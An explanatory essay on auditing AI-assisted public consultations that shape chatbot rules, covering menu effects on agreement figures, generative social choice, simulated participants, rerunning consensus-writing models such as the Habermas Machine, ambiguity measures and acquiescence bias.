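The 80% agreement depends on which responses were ranked. Four responses make six pairs. Suppose one response is so bad that everybody and the Ranker put it last. They then agree on all three pairs that include it. If people agree with the Ranker on only 60% of the other three, the overall agreement is still 80%. Replacing the bad response with a good one could lower the figure to 60%, with no change in the Spec or in anyone's values. To check for this, an auditor could recalculate the agreement without each prompt's least popular response.

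The Ranker was also trained earlier on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influences how it interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. The auditor could measure this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec and checking how far agreement falls.

OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between people and the Ranker, proposed changes, and kept those that made the Ranker agree more with people's rankings. In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method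 missed. However, the human-led method wouldn't scale to a million people, because a researcher couldn't read all their comments.

One version of the automated method gave the model large batches of conversations, and the other gave it one conversation at a time. OpenAI reports substantial overlap between the two versions' proposals but doesn't give a number. This shows that batch size didn't matter much. The overlap is weak evidence that the proposals were right, because both versions used the same data and the same Ranker, and any misreading by the Ranker would affect both. An auditor would learn more from the overlap between the automated and human-led proposals.

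OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits, including that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that the automated results can change with the base model, and it recommends testing other base models. Participants didn't see the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them as their own. OpenAI staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

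The closest thing to a later round is CoVal's follow-up test, published in January 2026, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Its menu was narrower than the first because the responses to each prompt were so closely related. The full list had a 75% match with the public's ranking, compared with 61% for the original responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly because the sets of responses were so different, which is also a reason to describe the menu when quoting an agreement figure.

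In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. It does not appear to have published another round since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the document around five values, so the 80% measures agreement with a text that OpenAI has since replaced.

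An audit of the 2025 study could keep the prompts and have outside writers and another company's model write new responses. One of the four original responses could stay on each menu as an anchor. About 17 people judged each prompt, and splitting so few between two menus would reveal very little about any single prompt, so the auditor would average the change over several hundred prompts.

### Searching among all possible statements

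In generative social choice, every possible statement is a candidate, and a language model searches for good ones. An earlier pilot with hundreds of participants used this approach to write five statements representing Americans' views on how chatbots should personalise their answers.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) developed the method further. The method uses two kinds of query. A generative query asks for the statement, up to a given length, that the most people in a given set would support. A discriminative query asks for a prediction of how much one person would like a given statement. A language model answers both, using what people have written about the topic.

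The convener sets a maximum total length $B$ for the final list, and $n$ people take part. A statement of length $c$ needs at least $cn/B$ supporters, rounded up. With 200 people and a limit of 100 words, a ten-word statement needs 20 supporters. The algorithm first looks for statements that people would like very much. When it finds one with enough supporters, it adds the statement to the list, removes as many of those supporters as the statement needed, and continues with everyone else. When it can't find any more, it looks for statements that people would like less.

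The algorithm assigns each person to a statement on the list, with the number of people in proportion to the statement's length. If the model answers every query perfectly, no group large enough to be entitled to its own statement can find one that all its members like at least a certain amount, while they all like their assigned statements less than that amount. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the space.

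Real models make mistakes, so Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that depends on how large the mistakes are. One of their measures, $\gamma$, is the fraction of the best possible statement's support that the model's statement is sure to get. Nobody can calculate $\gamma$ directly, because that would mean checking every possible statement, but critics can show that it is low. Suppose 60 people in a group support the model's statement, and a critic writes one, no longer than the model's, that 80 people in the group support at the same level. Leaving aside the method's other allowances for error, $\gamma$ can't be more than 0.75. A counterfactual menu is therefore a good way to test a claim that a generator has searched every possible statement.

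Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE, a tool that runs this process with GPT-4o. On drug reviews and comments from a Polis consultation, it did better than four simpler methods at satisfying people and representing them proportionally. An auditor could give such a tool everything participants submitted, including what moderators rejected, and put the statements it writes to a vote. Like other proportional lists, the resulting list couldn't serve as a constitution by itself.

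Other tools suggest who is missing from a discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried one at a student assembly on campus sustainability. The tool transcribed the discussion, then described three people whom the decisions might affect and what each might object to. The 19 students hadn't considered some of these points, and some groups added questions about small local businesses to their list for an expert panel. The tool also wrote questions, which students found less useful because some were too general or repeated ones they already had. One student warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people.

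The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a good facilitator would have done as well. An auditor can most safely use the tool to get ideas about whom to recruit. If it describes a café owner, the auditor can ask some real café owners which options are missing.

### Simulated participants

New votes are the main expense in all of these designs, so the auditor may want a language model to predict them. The best evidence for this is in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a set of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side. A random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of everyone's preferences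 when a model filled in missing choices.

These were predictions about policies from two familiar programmes. A counterfactual menu is a harder test because it is meant to include ideas unlike those people have already judged. The model may also have to predict how a new statement changes people's minds about an old one. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) used data from America in One Room, an event that polled Americans before and after giving them balanced information. Across 526 simulated people and 72 questions, no model changed its answers the way people did.

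Simulated groups can also agree much more often than real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started from a real participant's first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people ended in full agreement 51% of the time. Simulated versions of those groups did so 85% of the time with a model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The gaps between real and simulated groups were almost the same in a comparison of 98 groups based on the answers people actually submitted.

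Much of the agreement in reasoning mode did not come from discussion. When Shao hid the other members' messages, 91% of the groups still ended with identical answers, presumably because one model was playing every member. When he relabelled the cards with neutral words, the groups agreed on a wrong answer 74% of the time. The puzzle has a correct solution, unlike most questions about values, and on a subjective task the simulated groups agreed too little. An auditor therefore can't correct a simulation by subtracting 40 points from its level of agreement.

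Simulations also tend to understate the differences between groups of people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) cites evidence of this, and of simulated partisans drifting towards the model's own position. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites similar findings about subgroups, as well as evidence that models' answers depend on the order and labels of the response options.

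This flattening is a serious problem for GAC. Suppose a simulation of the invented consultation gets every statement's overall support exactly right but gives both groups the same opinion. S5, with 88.4% support overall, then scores 0.781, and S4, with 86.2%, scores 0.743, so S5 replaces S4 on the list.

High accuracy on past votes can also be misleading. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from other people drew more agreement than disagreement. A model that predicted majority agreement for every statement would therefore be right about four times out of five without using any information about the participants. The auditor should compare a simulation's accuracy with that baseline, and check its predictions for each opinion group against real votes withheld from the model.

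A simulation that passes can reduce the number of human votes an audit needs. If its predictions for individual people have a correlation of $\rho$ with their real votes, combining the predictions with real votes reduces the number of human votes needed for the same precision by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. The reduction is at most a quarter for a correlation of 0.5, and almost two thirds for 0.8. Every statement whose support the auditor reports still needs some human votes.

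Simulated votes are also good enough for choosing which statements to test. If critics write 200 statements and there is money to test 30, the auditor could test the 20 that the simulation rates highest and 10 drawn at random from the rest. If people like several of the random ten, the simulation has been rating good statements too low, and the auditor should put more of the remaining 170 to a real vote. The model that simulates the votes shouldn't be the one that wrote the statements.

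## Repeating the steps a language model performs

In some consultations, a language model drafts a consensus statement, summarises hundreds of comments, or speaks for people in a discussion. The auditor can rerun the model on what participants originally wrote, without recruiting anyone new. If the second result contradicts the first, the software caused the difference, because the public's input was the same. This test matters most when the model's text goes straight to the developer. When a model only writes options for people to vote on, voters can still correct it.

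### The Habermas Machine

The standard design is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in six steps:

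1. Each person privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winning draft goes on the ballot.
5. The group members rank the statements on the ballot, and the same rule picks a winner.
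6. Everyone writes a critique of the winner, the models produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system samples 16 drafts for each of four places on the ballot, so people see four of the 64 drafts. The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements through chains of majority wins. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. Exact clones don't split the vote under this rule.

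In 2024 tests of the machine, 75 groups included a member who had trained as a mediator, and the other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. People preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two thirds of cases. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on each side of the question, rose by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 36%.

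Those results are averages over many groups, so they don't show whether the same five opinions would produce the same statement twice. An auditor can find out by repeating steps 2 to 4. The later steps are harder to repeat, because the stored rankings and critiques are about the original statements, which a rerun won't reproduce. The reward model could predict votes on the new statements, but the auditor would then be using part of the machine to check the rest.

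The simulated election needs repeating as well as the drafting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the team removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The paper also mentions that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for producing varied drafts, beyond blocking exact repeats. If all the drafts lean the same way, no voting rule can choose a different position.

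### Fourteen reruns out of twenty

Suppose the 200 participants in the invented consultation also each write a few sentences on whether the chatbot should report illegal activity. A language model turns their answers into one consensus statement. The auditor runs the model 20 times on the same answers, shuffling their order each time, and 14 of the 20 statements support reporting.

The share is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. A convener who ran the model once would have published a confident statement, and readers could not have known that about three in ten reruns fail to support it. Running the model a second time is a poor check, because two runs will take the same side 58% of the time if the other six statements all oppose reporting.

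More reruns narrow the interval, and about 320 would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. Even if all 20 statements had supported reporting, the lower end of the interval would be 84%.

The 70% describes the software, not the public. Participants might be evenly divided, or nine in ten might want reporting. To find out, the auditor can have people read the 200 paragraphs and count how many take each position. A consensus writer is probably easiest to sway when opinion is evenly split. Gudiño-Rosero has studied how the success of attempts to sway one varies with the balance of opinion.

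The count of 14 depends on comparing the statements' stances rather than their wording. Two statements in favour of reporting may share very few words, and a single "not" can reverse a statement. Embeddings often miss that "not", so people or a tested model should label each statement's stance without knowing which run produced it.

The labels should include "no clear position", because consensus statements often describe a disagreement without settling it. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a group statement because they consider the process fair. Of the six statements that didn't support reporting, perhaps four opposed it and two took no side. The auditor should also record conditions, since "report serious crimes" and "report crimes when a life is at risk" would lead to different rules.

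Tessler and colleagues measured stance by using embeddings to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People's positions on this line correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings, so the measure explained about 41% of the variation in those ratings. This is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of statements but too imprecise to label a single one.

### Separating the causes

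Five things can make the model's result change, and the auditor can test each one while holding the others fixed.

| Source of variation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Run exactly the same input again |
| Order of the inputs | Shuffle the paragraphs |
| Prompt wording | Rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning |
| Choice of model | Give the same input and instructions to another model |
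| Choice of participants | Use random halves of the participants |

The last test estimates how much the result depends on who happened to take part. It uses random halves of the participants instead of the bootstrap, which earlier provided the noise floor for votes, because the bootstrap repeats some people's paragraphs and a language model may process identical texts oddly. Also, if 200 people took part, averages from random halves of 100 vary about as much as averages from entirely new samples of 200 would.

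Halving the input could lower the quality of the statement, but probably not by much. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that summaries' scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

The auditor could draw 20 random halves, put each into five random orders, and run the model three times on each order. This is a nested design, because each order belongs to one half and each run belongs to one order. It takes 300 runs. Let $Y$ be 1 if a statement supports reporting and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of $Y$ then splits into three parts:

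$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_h\big[\bar Y_{h}\big]+\operatorname{mean}_h\operatorname{Var}_o\big[\bar Y_{ho}\big]+\operatorname{mean}_{h,o}\operatorname{Var}_r\big[Y_{hor}\big]$$

Here $h$ is the half, $o$ the order and $r$ the run, and a bar means an average over everything below that level. The three parts measure the influence of the participants, the order and random sampling.

In a small example, the auditor keeps all 200 participants, so the first part is zero. The auditor does five runs of each of only four orders, and 14 of the 20 resulting statements are supporting.

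| Order | Runs that support reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance between the four shares is 0.17, and the average variance within an order is 0.04. Order therefore accounts for about 81% of the variation and random sampling for 19%. The shares contain some sampling noise because each order had only five runs, but correcting for it leaves the 81% almost unchanged. Four orders are too few for a precise estimate, but the auditor would know to look at order first.

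This design is worse for estimating the overall share. Because runs with the same order give such similar results, the 20 runs provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and the interval widens from 48–85% to about 29–93%. To estimate the share, the auditor should use a new order for every run. Repeating runs with the same order is useful only for finding the cause.

The convener chooses the model and the prompt deliberately, so the auditor should report their effects separately instead of averaging over them. With two models and three wordings, the nested design takes 1,800 runs. The main and total effects measured from the grid of reruns then show how much each choice matters.

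Changing the model can also change more than the auditor intends. Tessler and colleagues trained their models on people's ratings and rankings of group statements. They report evidence that their older model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that was given only instructions. If an auditor replaced the older model with Gemini and got a different statement, the difference could come from the model itself or from its lack of training on people's ratings and rankings.

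### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, so the same input should give the same text. That text can still depend on the order of the paragraphs and the wording of the prompt, which are arbitrary. In the last example, they could decide whether the statement supports reporting.

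Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five AI agents. Each committee discussed a policy case for 20 rounds and then recommended one of three options. The team ran a small open model on its own hardware and fixed every source of randomness, so exact reruns produced identical transcripts.

They then gave the committees 20 versions of each of 12 cases: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts and options. The discussions still diverged, and the final recommendation often changed. They measure fragility as one minus the share of versions that lead to the most common recommendation. The 20 consensus statements in the invented example would have a fragility of 0.30.

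When the agents instead judged the case once without discussion, their decisions were often less fragile. This suggests that discussion magnifies small differences, because each agent reacts to what the others wrote in earlier rounds. The Habermas Machine has only two rounds, so small differences have less chance to grow.

The team also ran committees on commercial models through the companies' own services, where identical runs gave different results even at temperature zero. They measured this drift as the average distance between the committees' preferences in repeated discussions. Their growth rates for one health-policy case imply the following increases between round 3 and round 20.

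| Committee | Growth in distance |
|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 5.0 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 2.4 times |

Mixing models, which is often suggested as a way to make AI decisions more robust, made these discussions less repeatable unless the agents also had roles. Most of the models were small or are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. A convener who relies on temperature zero should still test some rewordings that don't change the meaning, which takes very little work.

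### Order effects and missing minorities

The evidence on input order is mixed. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise European Parliament debates. The summaries systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They were also less faithful to people who spoke languages other than English, and they represented left-of-centre parties better.

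Speaking order in a parliament isn't random, so part of the gap could reflect who speaks in the middle. But the gap shrank for all five models when the researchers changed only the method of summarising, so the models probably caused much of it.

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues describe language models as sensitive to input order, but the test in their appendix found no consistent pattern. They gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and scored how well the summaries represented the comments at each position. The scores varied along the list but were not consistently higher at the beginning, middle or end.

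The order of the input can still affect a summary even when no position is favoured on average. If a summary has room for 20 points, each new order might bring in a different 20 while giving every position the same average chance. The auditor would then see a flat line in Zhu and colleagues' test, even though the summary changed after every shuffle. Shuffling the actual input and comparing the results is therefore a better test than looking for a favoured position.

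Their evidence on minority views is more consistent. They collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked participants whether most Americans would disagree with them. Participants who said yes were represented less well in the summaries than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was in the same direction for every model they tested.

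They then used software to identify unusual opinions on ten topics. These scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, compared with a gap of 0.001 for groups drawn at random. The scores come from a model the team trained on 3,600 human judgements, and its ratings correlate with people's at only about 0.48. That correlation is too weak to rely on the score for a single summary, but the repeated gap is hard to attribute to chance.

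The variance decomposition would not detect a minority view that every rerun leaves out, because the variance would be zero. Switching models won't help if they all tend to leave it out. The auditor should list the positions in the original paragraphs and count how many reruns mention each one. If a tenth of participants hold a position that none of the 20 summaries mentions, the auditor should investigate, even if the summaries are stable.

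### Agents that speak for people

In a newer design, each person briefs an AI agent, and the agents discuss the question among themselves. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 5,947 simulated deliberations. In each, five agents represented invented people and divided a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy. Another model wrote the final budget.

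The researchers randomly varied message length, cooperativeness, how analytical the agent was, whether it stated preferences in numbers, speaking order, and which model it ran on. They measured each person's influence as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between that person's preferred budget and the final one.

Everything except the analytical style affected how much influence an agent had. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave numbers or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the four other models, and Mistral Large had less.

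In a repeat with 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to a person's own preference, compared with 68.8 for the budgets of groups without that person. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

| Change in the agent | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 points |
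| One step less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.45 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.75 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 points |

If the effect of length is steady, lengthening messages from 5 to 100 words adds about 3.4 points, more than half of what a person gains from being represented at all. An auditor should therefore treat message length as seriously as the choice of model.

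These figures measure influence, not how much the final budget would change if the same five agents repeated the discussion. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple task makes it hard to identify changes in the group's outcome. An auditor could run the discussion perhaps 50 times with one set of five agents, calculate the distance between each pair of final budgets, and then do the same with the speaking order reversed.

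Asking participants whether they are satisfied won't replace this test. In a further experiment, 746 people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for being represented by an agent, and 6.1 for a single AI that interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Each person saw only one run of each process, so participants couldn't tell whether another run would have ended differently.

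### Making the result steadier

A convener can ask people to vote on several drafts, so that voters decide the stance rather than chance. If each draft has an independent 70% chance of supporting reporting, there is a 76% chance that a ballot of four includes at least one that doesn't. The Habermas Machine would probably offer less choice, because it uses predicted votes to pick each draft from 16 and may favour the same stance every time. The convener can reserve a place on the ballot for each stance that appears in the reruns.

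Repeating a language model's steps mainly takes up participants' time. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, so participants would read about 500 words for four statements and about 1,260 for ten. The convener also has to bring participants back after the model has written the drafts.

*Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which people's AI agents write the drafts instead of a central model. Each person's agent can read all the opinions and add a draft if an important position seems to be missing. All the agents then rank the drafts, and the Schulze method determines the winner. This could widen the range of options, but an audit must repeat both the writing and the ranking, since agents do both.

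Without involving any participants, the convener can run the model with many orders, find the most common stance, and publish a statement that takes it. If 70% of all possible reruns support reporting, 20 reruns will produce a majority in favour about 95% of the time. If the share is 55%, that falls to 59%, and reaching 95% takes about 270 reruns. The method also makes any lean in the model permanent, because the less common stance is never published. In agent discussions, the convener can change the speaking order every round.

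Asking the model to be fair is easier but may not work. Cunningham and colleagues told models to give equal attention to all speakers, and this didn't reduce the biases. Summarising in stages, in which the model first extracted the issue, position, arguments and proposals from each speech and then combined the extracts, reduced the effect of speaking order. The differences between parties and languages remained. For 200 paragraphs, staged summarising takes at least 201 requests instead of one, and the auditor has more steps to test.

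Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar approach for large groups. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of tables. People could check the statements at every level. But assigning people to tables adds another source of chance. If a fifth of residents hold a minority view, about one table in nine will have nobody who holds it.

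Shimao and colleagues found that discussions in committees of agents drifted apart more slowly when the agents saw the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, in all four cases tested. But with the shorter memory, the agents may overlook a good argument from an early round.

Another approach replaces random drafting with a search. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A base model suggests likely next tokens, and a model standing in for each participant gives each token a probability. The search looks for the text $X$ that scores highest for the least satisfied participant:

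$$\max_X\ \min_i\ \sum_t \log \pi_i(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that participant $i$'s model gives to token $x_t$ after the text so far. The search produced statements that suited the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine's did. The participants in this comparison were language models, so the result still has to be confirmed with human participants. A search with fixed settings can remove random sampling, but the statement still depends on the base model, the participants' models and the breadth of the search.

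Blair and Larson also propose a lottery over complete statements. Its probabilities guarantee that no group could use its proportional share of the lottery to get a result that suits some of its members better and none worse. Two draws are supposed to differ, so the auditor should check whether the probabilities stay the same, not whether the drawn texts match.

Whatever method the convener uses, it should publish the spread of results. For the invented example, the notice could read, "Of 20 reruns, 14 supported reporting, 4 opposed it and 2 took no position." The notice should also name the model and settings and link to all 20 statements. This message is less simple than a single result. Some readers will mistake 14 out of 20 for a poll, so the notice should also give the number of participants on each side.

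Anthis and colleagues illustrate why the frequencies matter. They simulated 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents and highlight one that produced protections for agents that report problems, similar to the laws that protect human whistleblowers. By their own count, only 35 of the 1,000 policies contained such a rule, while 916 required human approval for some actions. A reader who saw only the highlighted policy could not tell how rare its protections were. The invented people differed between discussions, so the counts reflect those differences as well as the software's randomness.

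## Stable results that are still unsound

An auditor can rerun a consultation hundreds of times, get the same rules every time, and still have a poor guide to what the public wants. Reruns detect only problems that vary from one run to the next. If a rule is too vague to reject, or the question format encourages people to agree, every rerun has the same fault. A convener can also make an unstable result look stable by choosing which reruns to do.

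### Principles too vague to reject

The principle "The AI should do good" would probably win under any menu, moderator or clustering method, because people can agree with it without agreeing on what is good. In training, what the principle requires depends on how the grader model interprets it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this objection to AI constitutions in general, and recommends supplementing the principles with human decisions about particular cases.

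Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply a text, not by how vague it sounds. Each rater reads a principle and a concrete case, then answers two yes-or-no questions: does the principle permit this, and does it prohibit this? Let $q$ be 1 if the rater thinks the principle permits the case and 0 otherwise, and let $q'$ be 1 if the rater thinks it prohibits the case and 0 otherwise. Then

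$$x=\frac{q+(1-q')}{2},\qquad d=4\,\bar x\,(1-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of $x$ over all raters. The disagreement $d$ is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 if the raters split evenly. The principle's score, called DELTA, is the average of $d$ over all the cases.

In the invented consultation, S3, "Stay neutral on politics", stayed on the list in all eight reruns of the grid. Suppose the auditor asks 30 supporters of S3 from each opinion group about a case in which the chatbot tells a user that a candidate's claim about crime is false. In group A, 27 of the 30 think neutrality prohibits this, while in group B, 27 think neutrality permits it. Together the raters split evenly, so $d$ is 1, although it is only 0.36 within each group. The two groups interpret the statement they voted for as different rules, and no rerun of the votes would reveal this.

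A score can be high even when people agree. If a principle has nothing to do with a case, raters may answer "no" to both questions. Everyone's $x$ is then one half, and $d$ is 1. The auditor should choose cases within the principle's subject and report how many raters answered "no" twice. Scores are comparable only between principles tested on the same cases with the same raters.

Dong and colleagues also built a cheaper version that uses language models to write the cases and act as the raters. They compared it with human judgements, in which 30 people applied each of 20 university speech policies to 20 real incidents. The human and simulated rankings correlated at 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

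They then used the simulated version to test the common idea that vague wording wins broader support. In four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, they compared each statement's ambiguity with its support in the less favourable opinion group. They found no stable positive link in any conversation, and in the one about energy, the more ambiguous statements tended to get slightly less support. They also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine for ambiguity. In groups that started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, more slightly agreed or were neutral, and the share who disagreed hardly changed.

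An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a popular rule must be vague. But the Polis result doesn't rule out a moderate link between popularity and vagueness. If the simulated raters are no better on these topics than on university speech, a real correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.14, which is hard to detect with the 63 to 133 statements tested per conversation. Polis also records slight and strong agreement as the same vote, so its scores wouldn't capture some of the loss of enthusiasm seen in the Habermas Machine data.

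Real constitutions contain principles that are hard to apply consistently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and had five language models judge whether chatbot responses complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the scenarios. For a rule about recognising "universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", at least one model disagreed in more than 85%. The public constitution of 2023 has a very similar principle, so wording like this has passed both a company's review and a public vote. Some of the disagreement may come from the scenarios, which were ordinary conversations that often had little to do with equality.

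Small changes in wording can make a rule clearer. When He and colleagues changed a rule to "respect" everyone's privacy and other rights into a rule not to "infringe upon" them, disagreement among 12 ways of reading it fell from 0.345 to 0.096, where 0 is full agreement. But not infringing on privacy may require less than respecting it, so participants should vote again on the new version.

A list of clear principles can still be ambiguous when the principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose between two responses. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same response only about 73% of the time.

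The auditor can check an adopted principle by asking 30 of its supporters in each group to judge ten cases, including some where the principle conflicts with another adopted rule. Someone who wants to expose disagreement should write the cases. If supporters disagree about what the principle requires, the convener can put each reading to a vote as a separate statement, such as "Correct false political claims, whoever makes them." Checking all 75 principles of the 2023 constitution this way would take 45,000 judgements, more than the 38,252 votes in the original process, so the auditor could use simulated raters to decide which principles to check first.

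### A tilt towards agreement

Most statements on Polis are popular. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. The share is similar for statements with at least one vote (80.2%) or at least fifty (83.6%). Participants may write sensible statements, and moderators remove many of the others. But some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Every rerun that asks people to agree or disagree is open to the same bias.

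Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree with a statement put to them, and recommends offering a choice between two statements instead. The bias also varies with where the convener recruits. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* measures it as the gap between the share who accept a claim and the share who reject its opposite. The gap was about 12 percentage points on one online panel and 5 on a better one. Inattentive and fraudulent respondents explained an odd pattern in the worse panel's data, and attention checks did not fully fix the problem.

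If the bias raised support for every statement equally, it would not change the ranking or a list with a fixed number of places, but a fixed cut-off would let in too many statements. The bias is probably larger for questions that people have not thought about, and if so, it can change the ranking too. It may also affect the opinion groups. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports, from 160 tests, that the bias can distort or even reverse the relationship between two attitudes. Polis forms its groups from relationships of this kind, so the auditor should check whether one group tends to agree even with statements that contradict each other.

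An auditor can measure the bias directly by showing half the participants "The chatbot should stay neutral on politics" and the other half the reversed wording, "The chatbot should take sides on politics." Suppose 85% agree with the original, 70% disagree with the reversed version, and nobody passes. If the bias is equally strong for both wordings, real support is halfway between these figures, at 77.5%. If both opinion groups respond this way, the correction lowers the GAC score from 0.72 to 0.60.

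The reversed statement should be plain. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against questions that begin "wouldn't you agree", because it isn't always clear what "yes" means. An auditor who uses simulated participants should give them reversed wordings too.

People may also agree with a rule because nobody has mentioned its downsides. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%. Support for "Protect privacy" might also fall if the statement continued "even if this makes answers less useful." Since people could reject any rule if its stated downside were frightening enough, the auditor should give a realistic downside for each competing rule, or describe a conflict between two rules and ask which should take priority.

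Polis automatically records an agree vote from each statement's author. This adds a little more agreement, even for the 18.5% of scored statements whose authors Gelauff predicted would disagree with them. On average, though, authors seemed slightly more favourable to their own statement than to the next one they voted on. The extra vote also matters only when few other people have voted. If seven of ten people in a group agree with a statement, the automatic vote raises Polis's estimate of the group's support from 66.7% to 69.2%. If 70 of 100 agree, it adds only about 0.3 percentage points.

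### Options missing from every run

After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Some voters heard a list of five issues and could name another, but only 8% did. When Pew asked other voters without a list, 43% named an issue that was not among the five. Pew had randomised the order of the list, so a test for order effects would not have revealed the problem. Repeating the survey with the same list would probably have given the same misleading result.

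Letting participants add options therefore doesn't ensure that the missing ones appear. In Gelauff's data, only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement. An audit can replace the seed statements and still leave the other limits on what people suggest in place. For example, the 2023 participants were all Americans, and another thousand Americans recruited in the same way would be unlikely to raise a problem that mainly affects people in other countries.

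An inclusion share can't reveal a blind spot, because a statement that no rerun offered has no share. The auditor should list what stayed the same in every run and test each item, at least on a small scale.

| Kept the same | What the audit could miss | A small test |
|---|---|---|
| The question, "What rules should the chatbot follow?" | Views on who should interpret the rules, or whether to build the chatbot | Ask an open question before showing any statements |
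| Country and language | Problems and meanings that are specific to other places | Interview people elsewhere in their own language |
| Recruitment | People who don't follow news about AI | Recruit some people without that requirement |
| Convener | Criticism that people won't give to this organisation | Have another organisation ask |

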